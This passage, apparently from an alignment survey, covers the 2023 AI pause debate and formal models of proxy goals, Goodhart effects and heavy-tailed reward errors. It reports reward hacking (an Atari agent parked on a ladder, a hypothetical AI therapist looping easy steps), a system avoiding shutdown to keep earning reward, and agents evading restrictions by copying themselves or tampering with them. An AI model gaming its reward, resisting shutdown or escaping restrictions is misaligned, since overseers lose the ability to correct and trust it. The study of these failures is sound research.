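Other opponents thought the letter was wrong about the technology or the policy. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, pointed to the good that advanced AI was doing in education, health care and food. He said that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and Fortune quoted him as saying that having them pause technologies they didn't understand would be "awful innovation policy". These objections don't address the proxy argument, but they identify a real drawback, because a pause also harms people who would have benefited from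 a better medical tool.

LeCun rejected the argument itself. In June 2023, he and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, at a Munk Debate in Toronto. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun argued that engineers would make AI safe step by step, as they had done with jet engines.

About two thirds of the audience supported the motion before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards. The side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, so LeCun and Mitchell won, even though most of the audience still disagreed with them. The result is a poor measure of support for a pause, because someone can believe AI poses an existential threat and still think a pause would fail or make things worse.

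### From dangerous proxies to a pause

The conclusion that companies should have stopped training for six months in 2023 needs at least three premises beyond the five in the classic argument.

1. *Timing.* The systems that companies were about to train would be dangerous, or people needed to start preparing then for dangerous systems that would come later.
2. *Progress.* During a pause, people would get better at making AI safe, or at regulating it, by more than they would lose by waiting.
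3. *Competitors.* Less careful developers would not use the pause to take the lead.

Russell and Bengio both defended the first premise mainly by arguing that governments act slowly. Few of the letter's supporters defended it by saying that the next system would be catastrophic. Russell cited a lesson that the biologist Paul Berg drew from the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on restrictions for genetic engineering. Berg thought it was too late to regulate a new technology once commercial interests dominated the discussion. On this view, the right time to pause is well before the danger arrives.

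Yudkowsky gave another reason not to wait for clear evidence: a lab might cross a critical line without noticing. Benjamin Rosman, a signatory who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec, similarly worried that people might have "one shot at getting something right". Companies have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without causing an irreversible catastrophe. This counts against the view that the next generation would be fatal, but it doesn't show whether six months of preparation in 2023 would have been useful later.

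The second premise drew the most criticism, because people objected to it for opposite reasons. Yudkowsky thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, so six months would achieve very little. Even the institute admitted in its FAQ that the measures it wanted would take longer than the pause, but it hoped the pause would help build the political will for them.

Nora Belrose's essay "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", part of a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a pause could do harm. She thought safety researchers made progress mainly by testing their ideas on advanced models, so they would learn more slowly if companies stopped producing new ones. She also worried that companies would jump to much larger models when the pause ended. For example, suppose the largest training run companies can afford doubles every six months. Without a pause,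 they might train models with 1, 2 and 4 units of computing power, and researchers could study each in turn. If a pause removes the second model, companies go straight from 1 to 4, and researchers lose the chance to find problems at 2.

This is a stronger objection to a long pause than to a short one. In March 2023, outside researchers had only just begun to study GPT-4, and the letter would have left them free to continue. A pause of several years would give them less and less new material, and would make the jump at the end larger. In the forum debate, supporters of a longer moratorium, including David Manheim, had in mind international rules that governments would introduce gradually. Such rules could also raise the limit in small steps, so that developers didn't skip a stage. But they would take years to negotiate, and an immediate pause was attractive partly because it didn't require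 a treaty.

The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the pause would mainly restrain OpenAI while other companies, including some whose staff had signed the letter, improved their models. They could both be right, because a rival three months behind OpenAI would catch up during a six-month pause, while a country two years behind would still be eighteen months behind. A pause that bound only the leader would therefore matter most in the race between the leading companies, but the institute did ask for the pause to include "all key actors".

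Russell was impatient with people who answered every proposal with "but China". He said China had already announced rules so strict that some people read them as a ban on language models. That reading proved wrong, since Chinese companies went on to release many of them. He also argued that a rival's willingness to do something dangerous isn't a good reason to do it first. This is persuasive if the danger comes from losing control of the system, because then nobody gains by winning the race, but less so if the winner would control the system and could use it against everyone else.

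A pause would also have needed a definition of "more powerful than GPT-4". In its FAQ, the institute suggested using the total computation in a training run, which it called "a good proxy" for how powerful a system is. A legal limit would turn that proxy into a target. Companies would have a reason to get more capability out of each unit of computation, and computation would gradually stop being a measure of what regulators cared about. Yudkowsky's falling limit was meant to deal with this, but it would not have caught improvements made after the initial training, which have become increasingly important.

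People who agreed about the danger could still disagree about the pause, as a rough calculation shows. Someone might give the classic argument a 33% chance of being right, think that if it is right the next generation of systems has a 3% chance of causing the catastrophe, and expect six months of extra preparation to remove a tenth of that danger. The pause would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by about one in a thousand, which would be well worth six months' delay with everyone's life at stake. But if the same person thought that a sudden jump after the pause would add two in a thousand to the risk, the pause would increase the overall risk. Little evidence supports any of these numbers, and the proxy argument bears directly only on the 33%.

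### What came of the letter

The companies did not adopt the pause. But according to Russell, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the weeks after the letter that the company would not be training GPT-5, and agreed that AI needed strict safety rules. One signatory, Peter Reiner, believed the letter had given companies some cover for being cautious, but he accepted that nobody could know whether they had slowed down.

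When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to a tougher draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing widespread public concern. The letter probably contributed to some of this, although the EU began working on its law before ChatGPT existed, and ChatGPT would have attracted politicians' attention anyway. A year after the letter, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) still described an out-of-control and unregulated race. Signatories who mainly wanted to start a public discussion could be fairly satisfied, but researchers who had hoped for time to work on the problem of wrong goals had to do it while the systems kept improving.

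## When leaving something out of the goal makes things worse

In 2023, both sides of the pause debate mostly assumed that a powerful optimiser with an incomplete goal would do harm, but they disagreed about whether anyone was about to build one. The classic argument's second premise, that strong optimisation makes the proxy diverge from the true goal, also needs support. Russell's informal version, that a system will often push whatever its objective omits to extreme values, doesn't specify when this happens or how much it matters. Several researchers have since looked for the exact conditions under which it happens.

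### A world with limited resources

The best-known model is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020). People in the model care about several *attributes* of the world, such as happiness and beauty. Their true utility, which measures how good a state of the world is, rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute has a minimum value, called its *lower bound*. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them.

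Nobody can list everything people care about, so a person gives a robot (which stands for any AI system) a proxy that depends on only some of those things. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the available resources allow. This model of the problem puts almost no restrictions on which steps the robot takes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lower bound. Suppose the robot stopped while beauty, which the proxy omits, was still slightly above its lower bound. Reducing beauty a little would free some resources without changing the proxy, and the robot could raise the proxy by spending those resources on an attribute the proxy includes. So the proxy was not yet at its maximum, and the robot had no reason to stop.

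The proof holds only if the attributes compete for the same resources. If sick workers produce less, a factory owner who counts only output still has a reason to keep them healthy, because reducing their health would not free any resources. Kulveit and colleagues relied on this when they argued that economies serve people because economies need workers and customers. The theorem applies once the things people care about are no longer useful for reaching the target.

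The first theorem also doesn't show that the final state is bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Sometimes the omitted attribute is worth giving up. In an example from Neth, *x* and *y* can add up to at most 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy counts only *y*. If neither can fall below zero, a robot that starts with 2 of each will end with no *x* and 5 of *y*, raising true utility from 6 to 10. This is the best state available, because a unit of *y* uses the same resources as a unit of *x* and is worth twice as much.

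### A feed that counts two things out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True utility is the sum of these four quantities. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while wellbeing is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

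The table shows one route the system could take. The starting point is invented, and the lower bounds are set at zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.74 | 6.00 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
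| Maximum proxy | 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility increases for more than half of the proxy's total rise. Raising an attribute from 2 to 3 uses 5 units of resources (9 − 4), while raising one from 6 to 7 uses 13. At the start, revenue and engagement quality need the fewest resources to improve, so optimising the proxy directs resources to where they do the most good. By the fourth row they need the most, and the system still takes resources away from diversity and wellbeing, though a small amount would greatly improve either. As the proxy rises by its last 0.14, true utility falls by nearly two units.

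Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried all six proxies that include two of the four attributes, and true utility ended below its starting level every time. But with the numbers used here, optimising a proxy that included three attributes would bring true utility to 17.3, above where it started, while a proxy with only one would bring it to 10. So even in a model where the system drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, optimising a fairly complete proxy can leave people better off than not optimising.

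### How bad the result can get

The second theorem is about the size of the loss and requires a condition called *compactness*. For any level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that the resources allow, ignoring the lower bounds, must include its boundary and not stretch out to infinity. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach states that are either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

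If compactness holds, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring true utility down to or below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if compactness fails, a robot could maximise some incomplete proxy while true utility kept returning to at least some fixed level, however low the bounds were.

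The proviso about the lower bound matters in the table, where true utility ends at 14.1 because diversity and wellbeing can't fall below zero. Allowing negative values would not change this result, because their squares are positive, so making users miserable would use up resources instead of freeing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the feed as meeting the theorem's conditions, but strictly it doesn't, because the theorem assumes that reducing an attribute always frees resources.

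The theorem applies to a slightly changed example in which diversity and wellbeing can fall below zero, and each unit below zero frees one unit of resources. If both have a lower bound of −10, the system ends with 7.75 each of revenue and engagement quality, and true utility is −4.5. If the lower bound is −50, it ends with 10 of each, and true utility is −80. Compared with a lower bound of zero, people in the second case lose a total of 100 units of diversity and wellbeing and gain about 6 units of revenue and engagement quality.

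The harm an incomplete goal can do therefore depends on how bad the omitted things can get and whether the system can make them that bad. A feed with no diversity shows everybody the same posts, which is dull but not catastrophic. A system that could affect whether people have food or breathable air could do much more harm if its goal left these out.

The model also doesn't guarantee an early improvement like the one in the table. A wasteful robot might ruin the community's wellbeing in its first step for a tiny increase in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if people know nothing about the robot's route, they can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately. They get better results by assuming that the robot doesn't waste resources and that people update its goal over time.

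### When the proxy leaves people worse off than before

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak: it can hold even when maximising the proxy does no harm. In his example of happiness and beauty, maximising happiness alone leads to the same final state, worth 4.25, wherever people start. People who started with 3 of each end up worse off, but people who started with 2 of each, a state worth 4, end up slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases.

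Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get. If utility never falls below a certain level, then the states with at least that much utility include every state the resources allow. That set is unbounded when the attributes' lower bounds are ignored, because an attribute can always be reduced further, so the set isn't compact. But proxies can fail even when utility has a lower limit. Neth applies an S-shaped function to the sum of happiness and beauty, so that true utility always lies between 0 and 1. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the system makes the same bad trades as before, but compactness no longer holds.

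He suggests two other conditions.

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than the present.

Maximising the proxy takes every omitted attribute to its lower bound, by the first theorem. The result therefore can't be the best possible state if Minimal Balance holds, and it is worse than doing nothing if Actual Balance holds. In the example of happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, because the best state has 3.32 of each. Actual Balance holds only for people who start with 3 of each.

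Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. The feed in the table starts with a true utility of 16. A feed with no diversity but 5.77 of each of the other three attributes would have a true utility of 17.3, so losing diversity alone need not make things worse, and the same is true of wellbeing. Actual Balance therefore does not hold, but the system still does harm because it gives up both diversity and wellbeing. A condition about losing all the omitted attributes together would cover this case.

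Neth defends Actual Balance with Chesterton's fence, the idea that people should be slow to remove something when they don't know why it is there. If the world is already fairly balanced, completely losing something important is likely to make it worse. This is persuasive for a research department, where no number of extra papers would make up for having nothing significant to report. But Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it supports. Anyone who accepts that losing some omitted attribute would outweigh every possible gain needs only the short proof of the first theorem to conclude that maximising the proxy does harm. The disagreement is then about facts, such as what a particular proxy omits and whether the system can remove it completely.

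Neth also measures the loss from optimising a proxy in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is how much worse the state where the proxy is highest is than the best possible state. For happiness and beauty, it is about 2.4. *Actual proxy loss* is how much worse the state where the proxy is highest is than the starting state. It is 1.75 from the higher starting point and −0.25, a gain, from the lower one.

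These figures are useful because finding out the true goal also uses up utility. Suppose working out how to value and measure beauty would use up 3 units. People could then reach the best state but would be left with only 3.64, while the proxy would give them 4.25. People who start with 2 of each should therefore use the proxy, while those who start with 3 of each should do neither, because they already have 6, which is more than either option would give them.

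### Small disagreements in the wrong place

An AI system might know about everything people care about and still get some of it wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study whether a test before release could catch such errors. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values are close enough to human values to pass a test. The agent then optimises the world with increasing power. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values *catastrophic* if, whatever optimisation method it uses, the expected value for humans falls to that of the worst available state as the agent's power increases without limit.

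Their simplest example is an agent that controls two railway switches. Two trains are approaching a junction, and they will crash if both turn.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent values three of the four settings exactly as people do, but it values the crash most. How much this matters depends on how hard the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues describe one kind of optimiser that multiplies each state's starting probability by *e*ᵏᵍ, where *g* is the agent's value for the state and *k* is the agent's optimising power. It then rescales the results to add up to one. If all four settings start out equally likely, the formula gives these results.

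| Optimising power (*k*) | Chance of a crash | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

With weak optimisation, the agent's one mistake makes little difference. At *k* = 1 its results are close to those of choosing a setting at random, which would cause a crash a quarter of the time.

Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, catastrophic values can pass the test whenever it permits disagreement about even one state. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, so a test that allowed disagreement about one setting in a million would not be strict enough. A less strict test can be enough if people regard many states as perfect. The agent can't rank a crash above a perfect score, so to prefer the crash it would have to be wrong about every perfect state as well. If people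 considered half the settings perfect, the agent would have to disagree with them about more than half of the settings.

Real situations often vary continuously, and testers usually tolerate small differences. Cross and colleagues therefore consider a second test, which allows disagreements larger than some tolerance only in a small share of cases. They show that catastrophic values can pass this test however small the tolerance and the share are. They prove this by taking human values, lowering the highest ones slightly, and adding a very narrow spike at the worst state, so that this state gets the top score. The lowering stays within the tolerance, and the spike is so narrow that a random test will almost never land on it. A strong enough optimiser will still find it, because it searches for the highest score.

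Cross and colleagues use "catastrophic" in a technical sense. They rescale human values so that the worst available state has a value of 0. If an agent could choose only between pleasant holidays, "catastrophe" would mean the least pleasant one. As with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's lower bounds, the practical danger depends on what the agent can bring about.

### Counting everything but weighing it wrongly

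Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that includes every attribute people care about but gives some of them the wrong weight. Such a proxy at least prevents pure waste, because the agent will end up in a state where no attribute could improve without another getting worse. But some of these states may be very bad, and Cross and colleagues show that for each one there is a proxy that includes every attribute and still leads there. They imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and has accurate figures for both meals served and customer satisfaction. It could value both and still buy the cheapest ingredients, because it regards a few more meals as worth any loss of satisfaction.

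How wrong the weights have to be to do serious damage depends on the situation. In Neth's example, suppose the proxy counts both happiness and beauty but gives happiness twice the weight it should have. The system will end with 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, for a total of 6.47, which is 97% of the best possible. With five times the right weight, the total is 87% of the best possible. The system gives up beauty completely only when happiness has at least 19 times the right weight. Moderately wrong weights therefore do little damage here, although extreme ones do as much as leaving beauty out. Reaching the worst possible state through wrong weights would require a set of possibilities that Cross and colleagues describe as "not terribly natural".

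### Existence and likelihood

Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They regard the spike in their proof as unnatural and expect most of the natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values.

Estimating the likelihood would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that training favours simple functions, and they cite some evidence for this. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so choosing a suitable language can make any particular function look very likely or very unlikely. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments applies here too, since we can't infer how often training leads to a bad result from the fact that one exists.

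Still, a low error rate is less reassuring when a system searches for the highest score. Suppose an agent can choose among a million states, and each has an independent one in a million chance of receiving a mistaken top score. An agent that picked a state at random would almost certainly avoid a mistake. But there is about a 63% chance that at least one mistake exists, and a thorough search would find it. Disasters such as train crashes are also rare in training data, because nobody causes them deliberately to provide examples. Training may therefore provide the least information about the states where a mistake would do the most damage. But real errors are not independent, and a model that has learned why one crash is bad will probably recognise others. The likelihood of a bad outcome therefore depends on how large the errors are and where they occur, which can't be determined from a theorem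 about existence.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A proxy can also go wrong by including something that people don't value for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) opens with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables, or dislike them but eat them to stay healthy. An assistant that can't tell which might cook more vegetables when Alice would have preferred a healthier kind of ice cream.

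Marklund and colleagues construct a case where a small error of this kind leads to the worst possible result. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state that gives no reward. From there it can move to a preparatory step, which gives a reward of −1, and then to the real goal, which gives a large reward. It then returns to the ordinary state and has to wait for another chance.

Suppose the real goal is worth 100 and each wait lasts 50 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 52 steps and earns 99, or about 1.9 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the preparatory step a reward of 5. Under the proxy, a full cycle scores 105, or about 2.0 per step, but staying at the preparatory step scores 5 per step. The agent will therefore stay there forever and never reach the goal. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. A mistaken reward of 2 would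 lead to the same behaviour.

The problem depends on the long wait between chances. If each new chance came after a single step, a cycle would take 3 steps and score 35 per step, and the agent would complete every cycle. Marklund and colleagues expect this kind of problem where the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly but a step towards it is easy to repeat.

Marklund and colleagues also explain how a common way of learning from human feedback could cause the error. People compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and developers train a reward model as if people always preferred the clip with more reward. But people also consider where each clip is heading, so they may prefer an agent that is climbing towards a key to one that is standing still, although neither has achieved anything yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from comparisons between single steps,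 the reward model learns how promising each situation is instead of how good it is in itself. In their example, an agent that maximises such a reward stays at the preparatory step. With longer clips, the reward model learns a mixture of how promising and how good situations are, which they argue also causes severe misalignment.

Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others in which agents learned to play Atari games from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it earned learned reward for being in a promising place. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward.

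Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for gradually longer. If the reward model gives credit for each short success, an AI therapist could score well by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely, since a cured patient would leave and earn it no more credit. They accept that a well-intentioned company would notice and fix this, but worry that the system might then pursue another intermediate step.

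The same error could make a system avoid being switched off, though for a different reason from Omohundro's chess robot. If people want the system to shut down and reward it for steps towards shutdown, it could collect more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

The main theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition of the error is probably too strict for real reward models. Developers who write a reward by hand can also use a known method to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. The problem is harder to avoid when a reward model learns from people's choices, because the same choice can reflect what someone wants or what they believe will get it.

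### Whether a simple model can test the extinction claim

All these models describe what happens when optimisation continues to its limit. They give very little information about how quickly a proxy becomes harmful, which matters to someone deciding when to stop optimising. Neth calls Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model only a proxy for the problem, because it leaves out uncertainty and strategic interaction.

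The models are even less suited to testing the claim that a wrong goal could lead to human extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine what a model would need to test that claim, without taking a position on whether it is true. They consider a version in which almost any goal would lead to extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. They call this "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" and point out that such extreme optimisation may never be achievable.

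They take an argument for the claim and work out what a model must contain for each step to make sense. They compare this to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle that dispute, however accurate it is otherwise. For the extinction claim, they conclude that a model must meet at least these conditions.

- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" are not basic parts of the model, because part of the argument is that they are hard to define.
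- The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has at least one way around restrictions, such as influencing other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or using something its designers didn't know about.
- The people who made the model were trying to represent reality reasonably accurately.

A rigorous proof also requires a model in which experts can work out the agent's best strategies. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model meeting all the other conditions would be too complicated for this. The real world meets them, but nobody can calculate a powerful agent's best strategy in it. Experiments are the usual alternative, but testing the claim directly could cause the disaster, and even indirect tests may require building more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might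 be unable to show whether the danger is real.

They raise this as a possibility but don't prove it. Someone might still find a model that meets every condition and is simple enough to solve. Still, their list shows how much the existing theorems leave out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, wellbeing is a number that the robot can change, so nobody has to define it. The railway agent can choose between four settings and can't interfere with the people who built the switches.

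Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting the question into parts that simpler models can handle. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems address one part, namely what happens to the things a goal leaves out. Combining the parts would need care, because a safeguard that holds in one model may fail in another. In Neth's example, people who start with 2 of each end up better off only because beauty can't fall below zero. If that limit were a legal minimum, a more capable agent might find a way to change the law.

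## When errors in a measure defeat the goal under strong selection

A proxy can be inaccurate even if it leaves nothing out. A reward model might take account of everything people want from an answer and still score some answers too high and others too low, because it learned from a limited number of human judgements. Across answers picked at random, these errors roughly cancel out. They matter much more when a search keeps only the highest-scoring answers, because an answer can get a high score by being good or by being overrated.

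The simplest model of this is

score = true value + error

and the question is what happens to the true value as the search demands higher and higher scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, both use this model. They find that the outcome depends largely on how often very large errors occur.

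### Two kinds of error

Suppose true value follows the standard normal distribution and the error is independent of it. The average option is then worth 0, about two thirds of options are worth between −1 and 1, and options worth more than 5 are extremely rare. In one case, the error follows the same normal distribution. In the other, it follows a Cauchy distribution, which also peaks at zero but produces extreme values far more often. The table is a worked illustration and does not come from either paper.

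| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 0.02 |

When error is normally distributed, true value makes up about half of any score. Large true values and large errors are both extremely rare, so a score of 100 most likely combines a true value of about 50 with an error of about 50.

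With Cauchy error, almost every option that scores 100 is an ordinary one with a huge error. An option worth 4 needs an error of 96 to score 100, while an option worth 0 needs an error of 100. Errors near 96 are only about 8.5% more common than errors near 100, but options worth 4 are about 3,000 times rarer than options worth 0.

The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as the Cauchy, this probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is *light-tailed*.

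The two searches differ more than a comparison of the columns at the same score suggests. With Cauchy error, about one option in 300 scores 100 or more, while with normal error no realistic search would find such a score. If each search keeps the top-scoring one in 300, the options kept have an average true value of about 2.1 with normal error and 0.01 with Cauchy error.

### Useless and harmful optimisation

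El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring options. They call it *weak* Goodhart when this correlation falls to about zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and *strong* Goodhart when it becomes negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

In their example of the weak kind, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution. If the average error is 0.1, the expected true value rises to 0.90 as the required score increases, then stays there. Raising the required score from 2 to 3 increases the error each option needs by 1. With exponential errors, good and bad options that passed at 2 are equally likely to have that extra error, so the search eliminates the same proportion of each.

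The strong kind appears when the probability of an error falls only as a power of its size, rather than exponentially. The expected true value rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. The Cauchy column of the table shows the same pattern. In these cases the search loses all its gains, but it leaves people no worse off than a random choice would.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the heavy-tailed case. If score and true value have a correlation of 0.9 across all options, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

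These figures are a good reason not to trust a high overall correlation, but they aren't general limits. With independent normal error, stricter selection always raises the expected true value. In another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, both true value and error follow power laws, and stricter selection starts to do harm only at around the top one in four million. If the true value has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores become more trustworthy. This might be the case in a field where a few projects are worth thousands of times more than the rest and reviewers' mistakes are modest.

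El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 simple algorithms that recommend content. The measure underestimated how much users' tastes would shift towards whatever they had already seen. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, yet the algorithm that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the algorithm that did best on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show how a test on fixed data can miss a problem that appears only once an algorithm starts changing users' tastes.

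### When bad options get the biggest errors

The assumption that a measure's errors are independent of true value is convenient but often false. For example, a reward model that favours flattery makes its largest errors on flattering answers, which are worse than their scores suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors. Selecting more and more strongly on the score then drives the true value down without limit, even though the average error is zero at every level of true value.

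Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine two forms of dependence. In the first, true value and error are both normal with an average of zero. Let *a* be the variance of the true value (how widely it spreads), *b* the variance of the error, and *c* their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be high when the true value is low. For high scores, the share of the score that is real is about

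(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

They show that if the true value varies more than the error, the true value keeps rising with the score, whatever the covariance between value and error. They call this *benign* Goodhart because the true value keeps rising even though its correlation with the score goes to zero among the top options.

The condition on the variances is needed because light tails aren't enough to make a proxy safe if the errors are large and favour bad options. Suppose the true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The formula gives −0.25, so a score of 100 implies an expected true value of −25.

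In their second case, the true value follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of zero. The errors are heavy-tailed and largest where the true value is close to zero, so selecting for high scores drives the true value towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word "strong" for this result, while El-Mhamdi and Hoang also used it for a decline back to the average.

In this construction, the true value falls faster as the score rises when the error's tail is lighter. If the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*², a score of 100 or more implies a true value of about 0.0001. If the chance falls as 1/*x*³, the figure is about 0.000001. This happens because, with a lighter tail, only options with true values even closer to zero can have a very large error. The example shows that the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome, not that lighter tails are generally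 worse.

### Staying close to the starting model

Kwa and colleagues asked whether penalising a model's KL divergence from its starting point protects the true value. They prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, such a model is no more useful than the original.

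A model can raise its average reward by changing very few answers. Suppose it gives its usual answers almost all the time, but with probability 10/*t* it gives one whose reward exceeds *t*. If the usual reward is taken as zero, this adds at least 10 to the average. The KL divergence from the original model depends on how rare such answers were originally. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of a reward above *t* was 1/*t*², with a light one, where it was *e*⁻ᵗ.

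| Reward threshold (*t*) | Share of unusual answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the model can get the same gain with almost no penalty by making its unusual answers rarer and more extreme. Users would see an unchanged model, except that one answer in 100,000 would get an absurdly high score. With light-tailed errors, the penalty stays at about 10.

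Kwa and colleagues note that the existence of such models doesn't mean that training will find them. They think that if developers subtract a fixed multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, it is more likely that both reward and divergence would grow, and true value might grow too. They are more worried about holding the divergence at a fixed level. A model with a large reward from rare errors could then increase its reward by making those errors more extreme, and it could free some of its KL allowance for this by giving up quality elsewhere.

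The result depends partly on using KL divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study limits based on Rényi divergence, a related measure that gives more weight to large increases in the probability of rare outputs. In the heavy-tailed example above, the order-2 version stays at about 4.6 in both rows instead of shrinking towards zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that such limits keep the reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails. This prevents runaway scores but doesn't guarantee that the remaining reward reflects true value.

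Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. They also give an example where this fails because the error depends on the true value. In it, true value is standard normal, and only options with a true value between −1 and 1 have any error, which is normal with mean zero. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors. They give the limiting true value as 0, though it works out at 1, because the best of the mediocre options need the smallest error to reach a given high score. Either way, further optimisation stops producing better options.

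### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues then tested two openly available reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and they gave Starling another 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The small model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the chatbot's text. The distribution of Starling's rewards on random text was ambiguous.

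Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also used a search method to find text that Starling would score highly. If 1% of the chatbot's answers used the best text they found, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, whereas in the heavy-tailed case reward can rise with almost none.

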